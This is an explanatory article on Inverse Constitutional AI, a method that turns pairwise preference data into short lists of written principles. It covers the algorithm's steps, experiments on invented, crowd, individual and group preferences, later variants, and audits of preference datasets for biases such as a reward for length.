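# Inverse Constitutional AI: recovering written principles from preference data

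## How the method turns choices into principles

Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI) summarises a large set of judgements about AI responses as a short list of written principles. Each judgement is a pairwise preference, meaning that an annotator, either a person or a language model, saw two responses to the same prompt and chose one, usually without giving a reason. ICAI looks for a few principles, such as "select the more polite response", that a language model can use to reproduce most of those choices. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues described the problem and a first algorithm for it in *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), which they presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. The name refers to Constitutional AI, a training method that works in the opposite direction, from written principles to judgements.

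### Judged cases and written principles

One way to tell an AI model how to behave is to give it judged cases. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of responses, the developer trains a second model (the reward model) to score the chosen responses higher, and the main model then learns by trial and error to produce responses that score well. Annotators can pick the better answer without knowing why it is better. A group can also often settle a particular case when it can't agree on a broad principle or on what the principle means, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes researchers who prefer cases for this reason. For the same reason, *Case Repositories* (2023) proposes a library of judged cases to serve as precedents alongside written constitutions. But RLHF typically takes tens of thousands of labels, and *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath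 and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that even public labels reveal little about a developer's aims, because nobody can take in that much information. Developers also have to collect new labels when their aims change.

The alternative is to write the principles down. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic replaced human labels for harmfulness with about ten plain-language principles, which they called a constitution. Their model first criticised and rewrote its own answers using these principles. A model then picked whichever of two responses better fitted a principle, and these choices replaced human ones in training a reward model. Ten sentences are easy to read and edit, but somebody has to choose them, and Bai and colleagues described their own selection as "fairly ad hoc". Words such as "justice" and "fairness" also come without context, as *Alignment as Jurisprudence* notes, so the model has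 to fill it in. Bai and colleagues also argued that developers cannot avoid choosing principles, because some set of them governs any general AI system, even if it stays hidden. ICAI tries to write down that hidden set, starting from individual choices between responses.

### Why preference data are hard to read

Suppose an annotator chose a response that was longer, warmer, better organised and more accurate than its rival. The record shows which response won, but not which of these differences mattered. There may not be one stable rule to find. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, note that the reasons behind a choice depend on context and can conflict. Reading more pairs by hand soon becomes impractical. One public dataset from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous models, holds 33,000 preferences.

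Training a reward model on the data does not make them readable either. As *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) explains, such models typically rest on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability. If responses A and B have scores $s_A$ and $s_B$, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

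Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The trained model can score any response, but the reasons for the score are spread over millions of parameters or more. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, calls most of them black boxes. Some newer ones split the score into dimensions such as helpfulness and verbosity, but the developer has to name these beforehand.

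Searches for bias in the data have been similarly limited. According to Findeis and colleagues, earlier work mostly needed specially collected data or looked for things a program can easily count, such as length. They also cite studies in which annotators sometimes favoured assertive or grammatical answers over truthful ones. A model trained on such choices may learn the same preference.

### The formal problem

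Findeis and colleagues define the ICAI problem as finding

$$\arg\max_{c}\ \{\, \text{agreement}(p_o,\ p_M(c)) \ \text{ s.t. }\ |c| \le n \,\}$$

Here $c$ is a constitution, $|c|$ is the number of principles in it, and $n is the maximum number allowed. $p_o$ is the set of original choices over a set of response pairs, and $p_M(c)$ is the set of choices a language model $M$ makes over the same pairs when given $c$ to follow. Agreement, or reconstruction accuracy, is the percentage of pairs on which the two sets of choices match, and "arg max" means the constitution with the highest agreement. Random guessing would score about 50%, since each pair has two options.

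Without the cap $n$ on the number of principles, a constitution could contain one rule for every pair, matching the data perfectly but explaining nothing. A low cap forces the principles to be general, but leaves out rules that apply to only a few cases. Findeis and colleagues chose five after trying one, three, five and ten on an invented dataset with three underlying rules, where gains beyond five were small. They warn that other datasets may need a different number.

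Under the formula, the best constitution also depends on the model $M$. If the model's preferences already match the annotators', it will reproduce most of their choices with a poor constitution or with none. High agreement therefore means little without knowing how often the same model agrees with the annotators when it has no constitution.

Findeis and colleagues describe the constitution as a lossy compression of the preferences, because a handful of sentences cannot cover every consideration behind thousands of choices, and some choices will come out wrong. The constitution reduces how much a person has to read and think about to see a pattern, but it can take more space to store than the choices themselves. Given the two responses, each choice is a single bit, so the 65 choices in one of their training sets would fit in the space of about eight typed characters, which is shorter than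 a five-line constitution. Quite different constitutions can match the annotators' choices equally often, so a good score does not show that the annotators had those principles in mind.

In his Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence*, Findeis (2026) classes the problem as a special case of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward an agent pursues from its behaviour. In ICAI, the inferred reward takes the form of written sentences.

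### The five steps

Findeis and colleagues' algorithm generates many candidate principles, tests them one at a time and keeps the best, because checking every possible constitution is infeasible.

1. **Generating.** A language model sees one pair at a time, with the chosen response marked, and proposes rules of ten words or fewer that might explain the choice. Each pair goes through two prompts. One simply asks for likely rules. The other tells the model that the annotator was looking for bad responses, in order to keep them from users, and asks for rules that pick out bad traits. This is usually a pretence, but a useful one. Annotators may reward a vice such as padding without meaning to, and in early trials a single prompt rarely produced both flattering and unflattering explanations.

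2. **Clustering.** Many pairs yield nearly the same rule in different words. An embedding model converts each rule into a list of numbers, placing rules with similar meanings close together, and a standard procedure called k-means sorts them into $k$ groups around central points. The choice of $k$ fixes how many principles go on to testing, and so most of the cost. If it is too small, a good principle can disappear into a group of loosely related ones and never get a test.

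3. **Sampling.** The algorithm keeps one principle from each group, at random.

4. **Testing.** A language model now sees each pair without the annotator's choice, along with several of the surviving principles. For each principle it gives a vote: first response, second response, or not relevant. Comparing the votes with the original choices gives every principle a count of right, wrong and not-relevant votes. Putting several principles into one prompt saves money, though one answer might influence the next. Findeis and colleagues expected this effect to be small for comparisons.

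5. **Filtering.** The algorithm discards principles that do not help, along with any that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the rest by right votes minus wrong votes and returns the top $n$ as the constitution. An optional extra round of clustering removes near-duplicates from the top of the ranking.

The ranking rule favours breadth. Call the share of pairs to which a principle applies its coverage, $k_p$, and the share of those pairs on which it picks the annotator's choice its accuracy, $a_p$. Over $N$ pairs its score is

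$$N \cdot k_p \cdot (2a_p - 1)$$

On 100 pairs, a principle that always applies and is right 60% of the time scores +20, and so does one that applies to only 20 pairs and is always right on those. The ranking treats the two as equal, although they are very different findings for someone trying to understand the annotators. The algorithm also scores each principle alone, whereas the formal problem concerns the constitution as a whole. Five principles that all get the same pairs right can outrank a more varied set that would reconstruct more of the data, which is one reason for the optional clustering at the end.

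Steps two and three are the most makeshift part of the design, and later researchers have mostly worked on them. Findeis says he and his co-authors chose k-means for its simplicity. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) replaces the random draw with a summary of the five principles nearest the centre of each group, so that a badly worded rule is less likely to represent its group. Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, rewrote the generation prompt to get more general rules and also tried clustering the preference pairs themselves. The testing step has changed too. Since version 0.4.2, the official code, *Inverse Constitutional AI*, makes about three times as many model calls by default to make the votes more reliable.

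### Checking the result

The vote counts describe single principles, so Findeis and colleagues test the whole list by giving it to a language model, called the constitutional annotator, with a pair of responses and no label showing which was preferred. They instruct the model to follow the principles where they apply and to choose at random where they don't. Reconstruction accuracy is the share of original choices the model recovers. If there are enough pairs, it is measured on ones not used to write the constitution. For comparison, a default annotator picks the better response without a constitution. In the published tests, the constitution helps most where the original annotators' preferences differ from the model's.

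The instruction to choose at random is hard to enforce. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that their standard prompt lets the model fill gaps in the constitution with what it already knows about human preferences. For their studies of individuals and groups, they used a stricter prompt that forbids the model to follow its own opinion. Even then, a constitution may be vague, or may contain two principles that favour different responses and no rule for which takes priority. Clifford and colleagues examine this difficulty at length.

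### A worked example

One of the invented datasets in Findeis and colleagues contains 30 pairs of replies. In one pair, the user asks, "Can you help me?" The first reply agrees to help but warns the user not to expect much effort. The second, which is the preferred reply, reads "Of course! How can I assist you?" The candidate rules and counts below are illustrative and don't come from the paper.

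A language model shown only this pair might propose that the annotator prefers a positive and helpful tone, shorter replies, or replies that end with a question. All three fit the annotator's choice, so only the other pairs can distinguish between them.

| Candidate principle: select the response that... | Pairs covered | Right | Wrong | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| has a positive and helpful tone | 12 (40%) | 11 | 1 | +10 | kept |
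| is shorter | 30 (100%) | 14 | 16 | −2 | dropped: does not help |
| ends with a question | 2 (6.7%) | 2 | 0 | +2 | dropped: below 10% |

The method drops the question rule even though both of its votes were correct. Two correct votes out of two would occur by chance a quarter of the time, so among hundreds of candidates, many would have that record by luck. Eleven or more out of twelve would occur by chance only about three times in a thousand. But requiring a minimum number of votes would also remove a rule that matters in only a few grave cases, such as refusing to help with a crime, if the dataset consisted mostly of everyday requests.

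If the constitution contained only the tone principle, and the constitutional annotator voted as it did in the test and chose at random on the remaining pairs, it would recover 11 of the 12 choices the principle covers and about 9 of the other 18. That is about 20 out of 30, or 67%. Any further gain would have to come from other principles.

### An earlier attempt under the same name

A month before the first version of that paper, Kostolansky (2024) independently used the same name for much the same idea in his MIT master's thesis, *Inverse Constitutional AI*. He worked in the opposite order, embedding and grouping whole preference pairs before asking a language model to write principles for each group from ten of its pairs. He checked each principle on 30 further pairs from its group, but never tested whether the principles together could reconstruct the dataset.

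The groups reflected the topics of the conversations and hardly reflected the annotators' preferences. On data about harmlessness, average accuracy ranged from 51.7% to 68.3% depending on the settings. In a more telling second test, Kostolansky relabelled 10,000 pairs, half using each of two known principles, and nearly every group was an even mixture of the two. He concluded that the approach had failed to extract a constitution, and suggested writing a principle for each pair first and then clustering the principles, which is the order Findeis and colleagues used.

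That change deals with the topic problem, since a rule about tone reads much the same whether the conversation was about cookery or tax. Another difficulty that Kostolansky ran into remains. Two different principles often favour the same response, and then the choice alone doesn't show which one the annotator applied.

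## Tests on invented rules, crowds, individuals and groups

Nobody knows the true reasons behind most human choices, so Findeis and colleagues first tested their method on data made from rules they had invented. They then tried it on the preferences of a crowd, two individuals and two regional groups. In each case they ran the method six times and compared the average reconstruction accuracy of the constitutional annotator with that of the default annotator, which has no constitution. They mainly used two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-3.5-Turbo and the stronger GPT-4o. Much better models have appeared since, so the scores apply only to models of that time. Repeating the main tests would have cost about $52 in fees.

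### Invented rules

GPT-3.5-Turbo generated the responses for three sets of 30 pairs, with three rules per set and ten pairs per rule. The neutral set used rules on which a model should have no strong opinion: cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon ice cream over raspberry. The rules in the conventional set favored true, helpful and polite answers. The reversed set was the conventional set with its labels swapped, so an answer that made up a reason why Paris is the capital of the United States was labeled as better. GPT-3.5-Turbo also wrote the constitutions and applied them.

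On the neutral rules, the constitutional annotator recovered 86.7% of the choices and the default annotator 37.8%. On the reversed rules, they recovered 84.4% and 0%. On the conventional rules, the default annotator recovered every choice, while the constitutional annotator recovered 92.2%, missing about two pairs in 30.

All of these scores come from the same 30 pairs that the algorithm used to write the constitution, which makes a high score easier to get. PairRM, a small reward model, reached 100% on all three sets after Findeis and colleagues fine-tuned it on them. But the labelled examples mattered. Another annotator, adapted from a method called PopAlign, generated its own principles for each pair without seeing any of the choices. It scored 38.9% on the neutral rules and 0% on the reversed ones, about the same as with no principles.

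Because the true rules are known, they can also be compared with the constitutions. Some principles match closely, such as "select the response that features a cat instead of a dog". Others are useless, such as one that tells the annotator to pick the response that mentions a specific flavour, lemon or raspberry, when both responses do. The lowest-scoring constitution for the reversed rules had five principles about unenthusiastic or vague answers and none about false ones. It still recovered 22 of the 30 choices, roughly what one would expect from an annotator that had learned two of the three rules. On the neutral rules, scores rose with the number of principles, from 52.2% with one to 75.0% with three, 86.7% with five and 90.0% with ten. Three principles could have covered the three rules exactly, but the algorithm did not reliably find one for each.

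For the neutral set, Findeis and colleagues give the colour rule as green over blue, yet their best constitution has two principles favouring blue and none favouring green. That constitution recovered 29 of the 30 choices. If the labels had favoured green, an annotator following it would have got most of the ten colour pairs wrong and could hardly have scored much above 67%. The template that generated the pairs also lists the preferred option first for pets and ice cream, and it lists blue before green. So the labels probably favoured blue, and the stated rule is probably a slip. If so, the constitution describes the data more accurately than the paper does, which is a small point in the method's favour.

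### A crowd's preferences, and the same preferences reversed

AlpacaEval is a public benchmark with 648 pairs of responses, each judged by four people. Findeis and colleagues took the majority choice, breaking ties at random. They wrote constitutions from 65 pairs and tested them on 65 others. In the tests on invented rules, the algorithm had already seen the choices used for scoring.

On the original labels, GPT-4o scored 68.5% with a constitution and 72.6% without one. Findeis and colleagues had not expected a gain, because the model's developers had probably trained it on very similar preferences. They concluded that a short, readable list could roughly match the model's own judgement. But the PopAlign annotator also scored about 69%, using principles that GPT-4o made up without seeing the crowd's choices. Learning from the data therefore did not improve prediction on these labels, though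 it did produce some informative principles. The best constitution begins with a rule to select the response that includes redundant information, which few annotators would admit to following. Findeis and colleagues went on to test rules of this kind on more than 13,000 preferences.

The gap between 68.5% and 72.6% is small, amounting to fewer than three of the 65 test pairs. Averaging over six runs may help less than expected, because the runs may have shared the same test pairs. Findeis and colleagues describe drawing random subsets for each run, but the default annotator's score only varied between 70.8% and 73.8%. Scores on fresh draws of 65 pairs would normally vary several times as much.

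The more striking result came from reversing every label. The default annotator now scored 26.9% and the constitutional annotator 66.4%, a gain of almost 40 points. GPT-3.5-Turbo, given the same constitutions, only rose from 35.9% to 39.5%. GPT-4o could evidently follow principles that ran against its own preferences, and the weaker model mostly could not. (Two of Anthropic's Claude models did better than GPT-3.5-Turbo with one of these constitutions.)

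It is less clear what we can conclude about the principles themselves from the 66.4%. When there are only two options, a model that agrees with the original labels 73% of the time can agree with the reversed labels 73% of the time by always picking the response it likes less. Findeis and colleagues included this comparison, and flipping the default annotator's answers gave 72.3%. So knowing only that the labels were reversed was enough to get the whole gain and a little more. The test shows that ICAI can discover the reversal from 65 examples and put it into words that another model can use, but not that the five principles captured the particular considerations behind the crowd's choices.

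Findeis and colleagues suggest how a poor list might do well here. A few principles that contradict the model's preferences may evoke an "opposite persona", which then chooses against those preferences even on pairs that no principle covers. The printed constitutions fit this idea. The best one and the median one both tell the annotator to select responses with "incorrect or nonsensical logic", which clearly contradicts ordinary good advice. The worst one, which scored only 53.8%, mostly has milder rules, such as preferring more technical language. Three constitutions are too few to settle this. A better test would score the pairs that the principles cover separately from the rest.

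More data made little difference. Findeis and colleagues repeated the reversed test with all 648 pairs, using half to write the constitution and half to test it. GPT-4o scored 61.5% with the constitution and 33.8% without, and flipping its default answers would have given about 66%. ICAI did beat PairRM, a reward model fine-tuned on the same examples, which scored 38.5% with the smaller reversed set (another table in the paper gives 46.6%) and 50.0% with the larger one. Findeis and colleagues expect that a reward model with far more data might overtake their method.

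### Which steps the method needs

Findeis and colleagues removed or changed the steps one at a time to find out what each one contributes. They used GPT-3.5-Turbo for the invented rules and GPT-4o for the reversed AlpacaEval labels.

| Version of the method | Neutral rules | Conventional rules | Reversed rules | AlpacaEval, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 86.7% | 92.2% | 84.4% | 66.4% |
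| One prompt, one principle per pair | 82.2% | 89.4% | 62.8% | 65.9% |
| Five pairs in each prompt | 83.3% | 98.3% | 69.4% | 72.1% |
| Near-duplicates kept | 80.0% | 93.9% | 83.9% | 70.0% |
| No testing or filtering | 51.7% | 69.4% | 31.1% | 40.8% |

Testing and filtering matter most. Without them, the algorithm picks its final principles at random from the candidates, and accuracy falls steeply on every dataset. This is unsurprising because the two generation prompts produce both good and bad traits, so an unfiltered list will probably contain principles that contradict each other. A language model's guess about why someone made a choice is therefore of little use until the algorithm has tested it on other choices.

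The remaining changes had mixed effects, and some results varied so much between runs that the averages are unreliable. For example, the standard deviation was 31 points with a single prompt on the reversed rules. Keeping near-duplicates helped on the reversed AlpacaEval labels. Findeis and colleagues proposed the opposite persona partly to explain this, since repeating a contrary principle might overcome the model's tendency not to follow it. They still recommend removing duplicates in most cases, because a shorter set of candidates costs less to test and the resulting list is easier to read.

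Showing the model five pairs at once also raised the reversed AlpacaEval score, to 72.1%, about what flipping the default annotator's answers gives. A rule drawn from several choices may be less tied to one conversation. But the same change lowered the score on the reversed invented rules by 15 points, perhaps because groups of five random pairs mixed three unrelated rules.

### Two users and two groups

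Findeis and colleagues also tried the method on individuals and groups. They picked two anonymous Chatbot Arena users with different preferences, one with 12 recorded choices and the other with 9, and used the method to write a constitution of three principles for each.

For the groups they used PRISM, a collection of 8,011 conversations in which 1,396 people from many countries compared 21 models, often on controversial topics. The creators of PRISM had noticed that people born in one region (Group A) ranked the model Mistral-7b unusually high, and that people born in another (Group B) ranked Llama-2-7b unusually low, but they had no explanation. Findeis and colleagues took 30 pairs in which someone from Group A chose Mistral-7b, and 80 in which someone from Group B rejected Llama-2-7b. GPT-4o scored as follows:

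| Whose choices | Own constitution | No constitution | The other's constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| User A (12 choices) | 93.1% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| User B (9 choices) | 94.4% | 88.9% | 79.6% |
| Group A (30 pairs) | 77.2% | 58.3% | 50.0% |
| Group B (80 pairs) | 61.5% | 57.1% | 37.9% |

As one would hope, each constitution worked best on the choices it came from. But the evidence from the two users is very weak. The default annotator already recovered ten of User A's 12 choices. With a constitution it recovered 11 in five of the six runs and all 12 in the other, a gain of about one choice. For User B, the average gain was half a choice. Findeis and colleagues had too few choices to hold any out for testing, for either user or either group. They accept the risk of overfitting because they wanted to explain these choices, not predict new ones.

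Overfitting is easy to see in User A's best constitution. One principle is to provide context about the word "plagiarism", and another is to avoid "unrelated commentary on exercise perceptions". Each of these probably describes one conversation. This is partly by design, since the experiment used a prompt requesting specific rules and forbidding generic ones. User B's constitutions look more like general preferences that might apply to new stories. All three printed ones begin with a rule against abrupt or incomplete endings.

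The evidence from groups is somewhat better. Group A's constitution recovered nearly six more pairs out of 30 than the default annotator, and its principles were consistent from run to run: be concise, avoid repetition, and leave out unrelated information. For Group B the gain was three or four pairs out of 80. Its constitutions often favoured more detail, but their other rules were mixed, and one was about "freshness and deliciousness". Swapping the constitutions made the results worse for both groups. Group A's rules did worse than chance on Group B's choices, as one would expect if Group A's sample favoured brevity and Group B's favoured detail.

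The way Findeis and colleagues selected the pairs limits what they can say about the people who judged them. Mistral-7b wrote every winning response in Group A's sample, so a constitution could score well just by describing how Mistral-7b writes. If its responses were usually shorter than its rivals', "be concise" would fit these pairs no matter who chose the responses. Linking concision to the region would also require the pairs in which Group A rejected Mistral-7b and the pairs in which people from elsewhere chose it. Findeis and colleagues offer concision only as a possible explanation. They also warn that someone could pick whichever explanation suits a prejudice about a group, and their software prints a caution with every constitution it generates.

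In one further test, they took 100 pairs from Anthropic's public data in which annotators had chosen the more helpful response, and 100 in which annotators had chosen the less harmful one. They wrote a constitution from each set and tried it on 1,000 new pairs of the same kind, using the cheaper GPT-4o-mini. Both constitutions beat the default annotator on their own kind of data, and neither seemed to transfer to the other kind. All the harmlessness constitutions contained a rule against promoting illegal actions, whereas the helpfulness ones often dealt with tone and engagement. This is better evidence than User A's 12 choices that a constitution can pick up what is distinctive about a set of preferences. But the contrast is an easy one, because a harmless response to a dangerous request often has to be unhelpful.

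### Better candidates

The later steps only select among the rules the language model proposes at the start, so a constitution can't be better than those rules. Henneking and Beger found in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* that many of the proposed rules were far too narrow. One was to select the response that engaged with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce.

They tried two remedies. In the simpler one, they ask the model for more general rules, then keep the principle nearest the centre of each cluster instead of a random one. In the more elaborate one, they group the preference pairs before asking for rules. They subtract the embedding of one response from that of the other, which should cancel much of what the responses have in common, including the topic. Topics had dominated the groups in Kostolansky's earlier attempt. They do this separately for content, style and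 sentiment, pick out sets of three pairs with similar differences, and ask the model for principles that explain all three pairs.

Henneking and Beger compared these versions with the original algorithm on three datasets. For the first, GPT-4o rewrote harmful replies according to five known principles. For the second, they took pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset with numerical ratings, and kept only those whose ratings differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. The third was a sample of Anthropic's ordinary harmlessness data. They also tried an unrelated constitution, with rules such as preferring cats to dogs, to see how well the judging model did without relevant guidance.

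| Data (training pairs / test pairs) | Unrelated rules | Original ICAI | Simpler version | Elaborate version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten by known principles (100 / 50) | 62.5% | 92.0% | 94.0% | 93.0% |
| UltraFeedback, clear differences only (1,000 / 500) | 46.95% | 71.2% | 73.8% | 76.2% |
| Ordinary harmlessness data (1,000 / 500) | 56.6% | 60.65% | 60.55% | 60.75% |

The elaborate version gained five points (25 test pairs) on the filtered data but only a tenth of a point (half a pair) on the ordinary data. On the ordinary data, all three constitutions were also only about four points better than rules about pets and ice cream. Henneking and Beger say that the responses there differ so subtly that people struggle to tell which one the annotator preferred. If so, the problem is the data, not the wording of the candidates, and better prompts will not help much. More information about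 each choice did help. Adding UltraFeedback's ratings to the prompt raised the simpler version from 73.8% to 76.8%, but most preference data come without ratings.

Henneking and Beger also checked whether the constitutions resembled the five known principles. A language model rated the similarity at 5.0 out of 10 for original ICAI and 5.4 for the elaborate version. But it gave only 5.8 when comparing the known principles with themselves, so its ratings are hard to trust. The constitutions also did not clearly improve a model's writing. When the researchers put one in the prompt of Llama 3.1 8B, an automated judge preferred the result to the model's usual response in 46.7% of comparisons, with a standard error of about five percentage points.

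Preferences can also be hard to capture because they may depend on the request. For example, annotators might want a long answer to a coding question and a short one elsewhere. Henneking and Beger could not extract rules with such conditions. Clifford and colleagues try to do so with a variant called ICAI+. They show a language model an inaccurate principle and comparisons that it predicts correctly and incorrectly, then ask the model to add conditions or exceptions that correct the wrong predictions while keeping the right ones.

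Someone judging creative work may weigh originality, style and coherence all at once. Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic ICAI*, argue that a single pass over each pair of responses misses much of this. Their method has a language model take on several personas, which debate why one response might have won, and then draws principles from the competing reasons. Either a language model or a decision tree, which applies a fixed series of simple tests, then uses the principles to choose between responses.

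Kingslin and colleagues tested Democratic ICAI on two benchmarks of creative preferences, LiTBench and MuCE-Pref. *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the underlying MuCE data as containing over 200,000 human responses and ratings from more than 30 psychological tests of creativity. Kingslin and colleagues report that, on average across tasks, Democratic ICAI predicted preferences better than earlier principle-based methods and prompts that ask a model to deliberate. This is some evidence that a wider range of candidate reasons helps when several criteria interact, although the reasons are still a model's guesses about somebody else's choice.

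Language models also preferred the constitutions that Democratic ICAI produced. This is weaker support than the gain in prediction, because a constitution can read well without predicting choices any better. People may not notice much difference between constitutions when they see the principles one by one. In *Beyond Preferences*, participants rated single principles from ICAI and from a rival method, and their ratings did not differ significantly on six of seven criteria.

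## Auditing what preference data reward

Before training a model on preference data, a developer may want to know whether the data reward something the model should not learn, such as padding or flattery. A principle can help show this even if it applies to too few pairs to be included in a five-line constitution. Findeis and colleagues therefore used parts of ICAI to search for biases, and other researchers have since built separate tools to do the same.

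### Testing suspicious principles

Findeis and colleagues ran the first four steps of their algorithm on 1,000 pairs, half from Chatbot Arena and half from PRISM. They kept 400 candidate principles to make clustering less likely to eliminate rules about uncommon situations. They then selected by hand those that looked like undesirable biases, and GPT-4o-mini voted on these across 13,253 preferences: 7,490 from PRISM, 5,115 from Chatbot Arena and all 648 from AlpacaEval. The table gives six of the 19 principles they reported, with principle accuracy first and coverage second.

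| Select the response that... | PRISM | Chatbot Arena | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| is overly lengthy and lacks brevity | 57.7% / 96.9% | 57.1% / 97.1% | 52.2% / 80.4% |
| contains redundant information | 35.1% / 3.0% | 39.7% / 12.8% | 44.7% / 7.3% |
| provides a numbered list format | 71.6% / 17.7% | 62.3% / 45.5% | 73.4% / 12.2% |
| presents a definitive stance without nuance | 49.1% / 31.2% | 57.1% / 11.4% | 58.6% / 10.8% |
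| is overly general and vague | 26.1% / 23.1% | 26.8% / 9.6% | 30.4% / 15.7% |
| emphasizes neutrality over providing information | 58.0% / 46.2% | 40.8% / 10.2% | 50.0% / 2.2% |

On Chatbot Arena, GPT-4o-mini labeled one response "overly lengthy" in 97.1% of pairs, and that response won 57.1% of the time. It is unlikely that nearly every pair contained an overlong response, so GPT-4o-mini was probably just picking the longer one. If so, the result shows a preference for longer responses, but not necessarily for padding. Responses with redundant information lost about 60% of the time on Chatbot Arena and 65% on PRISM, although GPT-4o-mini found redundancy in far fewer pairs. Longer responses also won more often on PRISM, even though its creators had instructed the models writing them to keep their answers short.

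The AlpacaEval results suggest that a bias should not be inferred from a constitution alone. Of the six constitutions that Findeis and colleagues generated from the original AlpacaEval labels, three favoured verbose or redundant responses. Tests on all 648 pairs gave little support for this preference. Across about 520 relevant pairs, the "overly lengthy" response won 52.2% of the time, which could easily be chance, and the redundant response won only about 21 of 47. The bias may still be real, since other researchers have found a preference for length in AlpacaEval, but these constitutions are weak evidence for it because each was generated from only 65 pairs.

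In the two larger datasets, responses that put neutrality ahead of information won 58.0% of the time on PRISM but 40.8% on Chatbot Arena. PRISM's annotators were often discussing controversial subjects, where they may have wanted balance. Findeis and colleagues also describe a preference for assertive answers, but their own figures don't support their view that it is especially common in political contexts. Responses that lacked neutrality in political matters won 49.6% of the time on Chatbot Arena and only 38.9% on PRISM.

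### Combining accuracy and coverage

On Chatbot Arena, the rule about numbered lists was more accurate than the rule about length, but it applied to fewer than half of the pairs. To compare tendencies like these, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, use a measure called strength:

$$\text{strength} = \text{coverage} \times (2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1)$$

Dividing ICAI's ranking score (right votes minus wrong votes) by the total number of pairs gives a value between −1 and 1 that can be compared across datasets of different sizes.

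Length covered about 4,967 of the 5,115 Chatbot Arena pairs, with 2,836 right votes and 2,131 wrong ones, for a strength of 0.14. Numbered lists covered 2,327 pairs, with 1,450 right votes and 877 wrong ones, for a strength of 0.11. A weak tendency that applies to almost every pair can therefore outweigh a stronger one that applies less often. The order reverses on AlpacaEval, where the length effect was tiny, with strengths of 0.04 for length and 0.06 for lists.

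The part of the formula in brackets is a version of Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two annotators agree beyond chance. This version assumes they would agree half the time by chance. The usual version estimates chance agreement from how often each annotator picks the first or the second response. That would distort the results for MultiPref, a dataset in which 77% of the recorded choices are the response stored second. The AI annotator sees the pairs in shuffled order, so this imbalance doesn't raise its agreement with the recorded choices. With the usual estimate, the strength of "is more concise" on MultiPref would shrink from −0.29 to −0.06.

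Strength is a poor guide to rare but serious problems. The trait "is more offensive" applied to only 70 of 10,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons. The more offensive response won about 61 of those 70, but the trait's strength was just 0.005. Refusals were relevant in 7% of the comparisons, and the response that refused won only about one time in eight, for a strength of −0.05. Anyone checking a dataset for safety needs to look at accuracy and coverage separately.

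### A fixed list of traits

Feedback Forensics is an open-source toolkit that reuses ICAI's voting step. It can take its candidate principles from ICAI, but most of the published results use a hand-picked list of 40 traits, such as being more polite or using more emojis. A fixed list makes results directly comparable across datasets, whereas ICAI words its principles differently each time. In a trial on 1,000 MultiPref pairs, Findeis and colleagues found that ICAI mostly generated rules about single comparisons, and that its constitutions did not help the judging model reconstruct the choices. But a fixed list cannot reveal a trait that nobody thought to include. In the same trial, ICAI's proposals included level of detail, which was not on the list of 40.

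The method depends on an AI annotator recognising the traits correctly. To test this, two of the researchers labelled ten traits on 101 Chatbot Arena pairs without seeing the model's votes. Where their combined labels and Gemini 2.5 Flash both treated a trait as relevant, they picked the same response 88% of the time on average, which is as often as the two researchers agreed with each other. This is encouraging, but some traits had three or fewer usable pairs, and the combined labels left out cases where the two researchers picked opposite responses, which were probably the hardest. Agreement was 95% on which response was more verbose but only 64% on which was more factually correct, so findings about accuracy are less reliable than findings about length.

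Gemini and the researchers agreed less often, 80% of the time, on whether a trait applied at all. This disagreement affects a trait's strength because coverage, the share of pairs the trait applies to, is one of the two factors in the strength formula. In the earlier bias study, GPT-4o-mini treated "uses more formal language" as relevant to 5.4% of PRISM pairs, while Gemini 2.5 Flash treated it as relevant to 59%. The trait's accuracy was similar with both models, at 62% and about 65%, but its strength rose from 0.01 to 0.17, making formality the second most rewarded trait in PRISM.

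With those cautions, Gemini's votes give the following strengths for some of the traits:

| Trait | Chatbot Arena | MultiPref | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| is more verbose | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| has more structured formatting | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| is more factually correct | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| is more polite | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| includes more ethical considerations | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
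| is more concise | −0.09 | −0.29 | −0.23 |

All three datasets reward length, but only MultiPref and PRISM noticeably reward politeness or attention to ethics. The preference for length also depends on the task. When Findeis and colleagues split the Chatbot Arena data by topic in the first version of the paper, verbosity had a strength of 0.20 for songwriting and −0.03 for professional emails. A model trained on the combined data might learn to write long emails that few people want.

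MultiPref also allows annotators to be compared, because two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo judged every pair. They mostly favoured the same traits, but to different degrees. The preference for verbosity had a strength of 0.30 and 0.32 in two sets of expert choices, 0.37 in both non-expert sets, and 0.38 for GPT-4-Turbo. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts and AI annotators may rely on simpler rules of thumb, which a list of simple traits explains better. If so, replacing experts with an AI annotator would make the data easier to summarise but more biased towards length.

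The toolkit can describe models as well as annotators, by comparing the trait votes with a record of which model wrote each response instead of with human choices. Findeis and colleagues used this to compare the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta released in April 2025 with an unreleased version that was on Chatbot Arena around the same time. Users noticed that the two behaved differently. Given the same prompts, the arena version was more verbose (strength 0.97), used more bold and italics (0.96), sounded more enthusiastic (0.95) and more often complimented the user's question (0.92). A strength of 0.97 means that the arena version wrote the more verbose response in nearly every pair.

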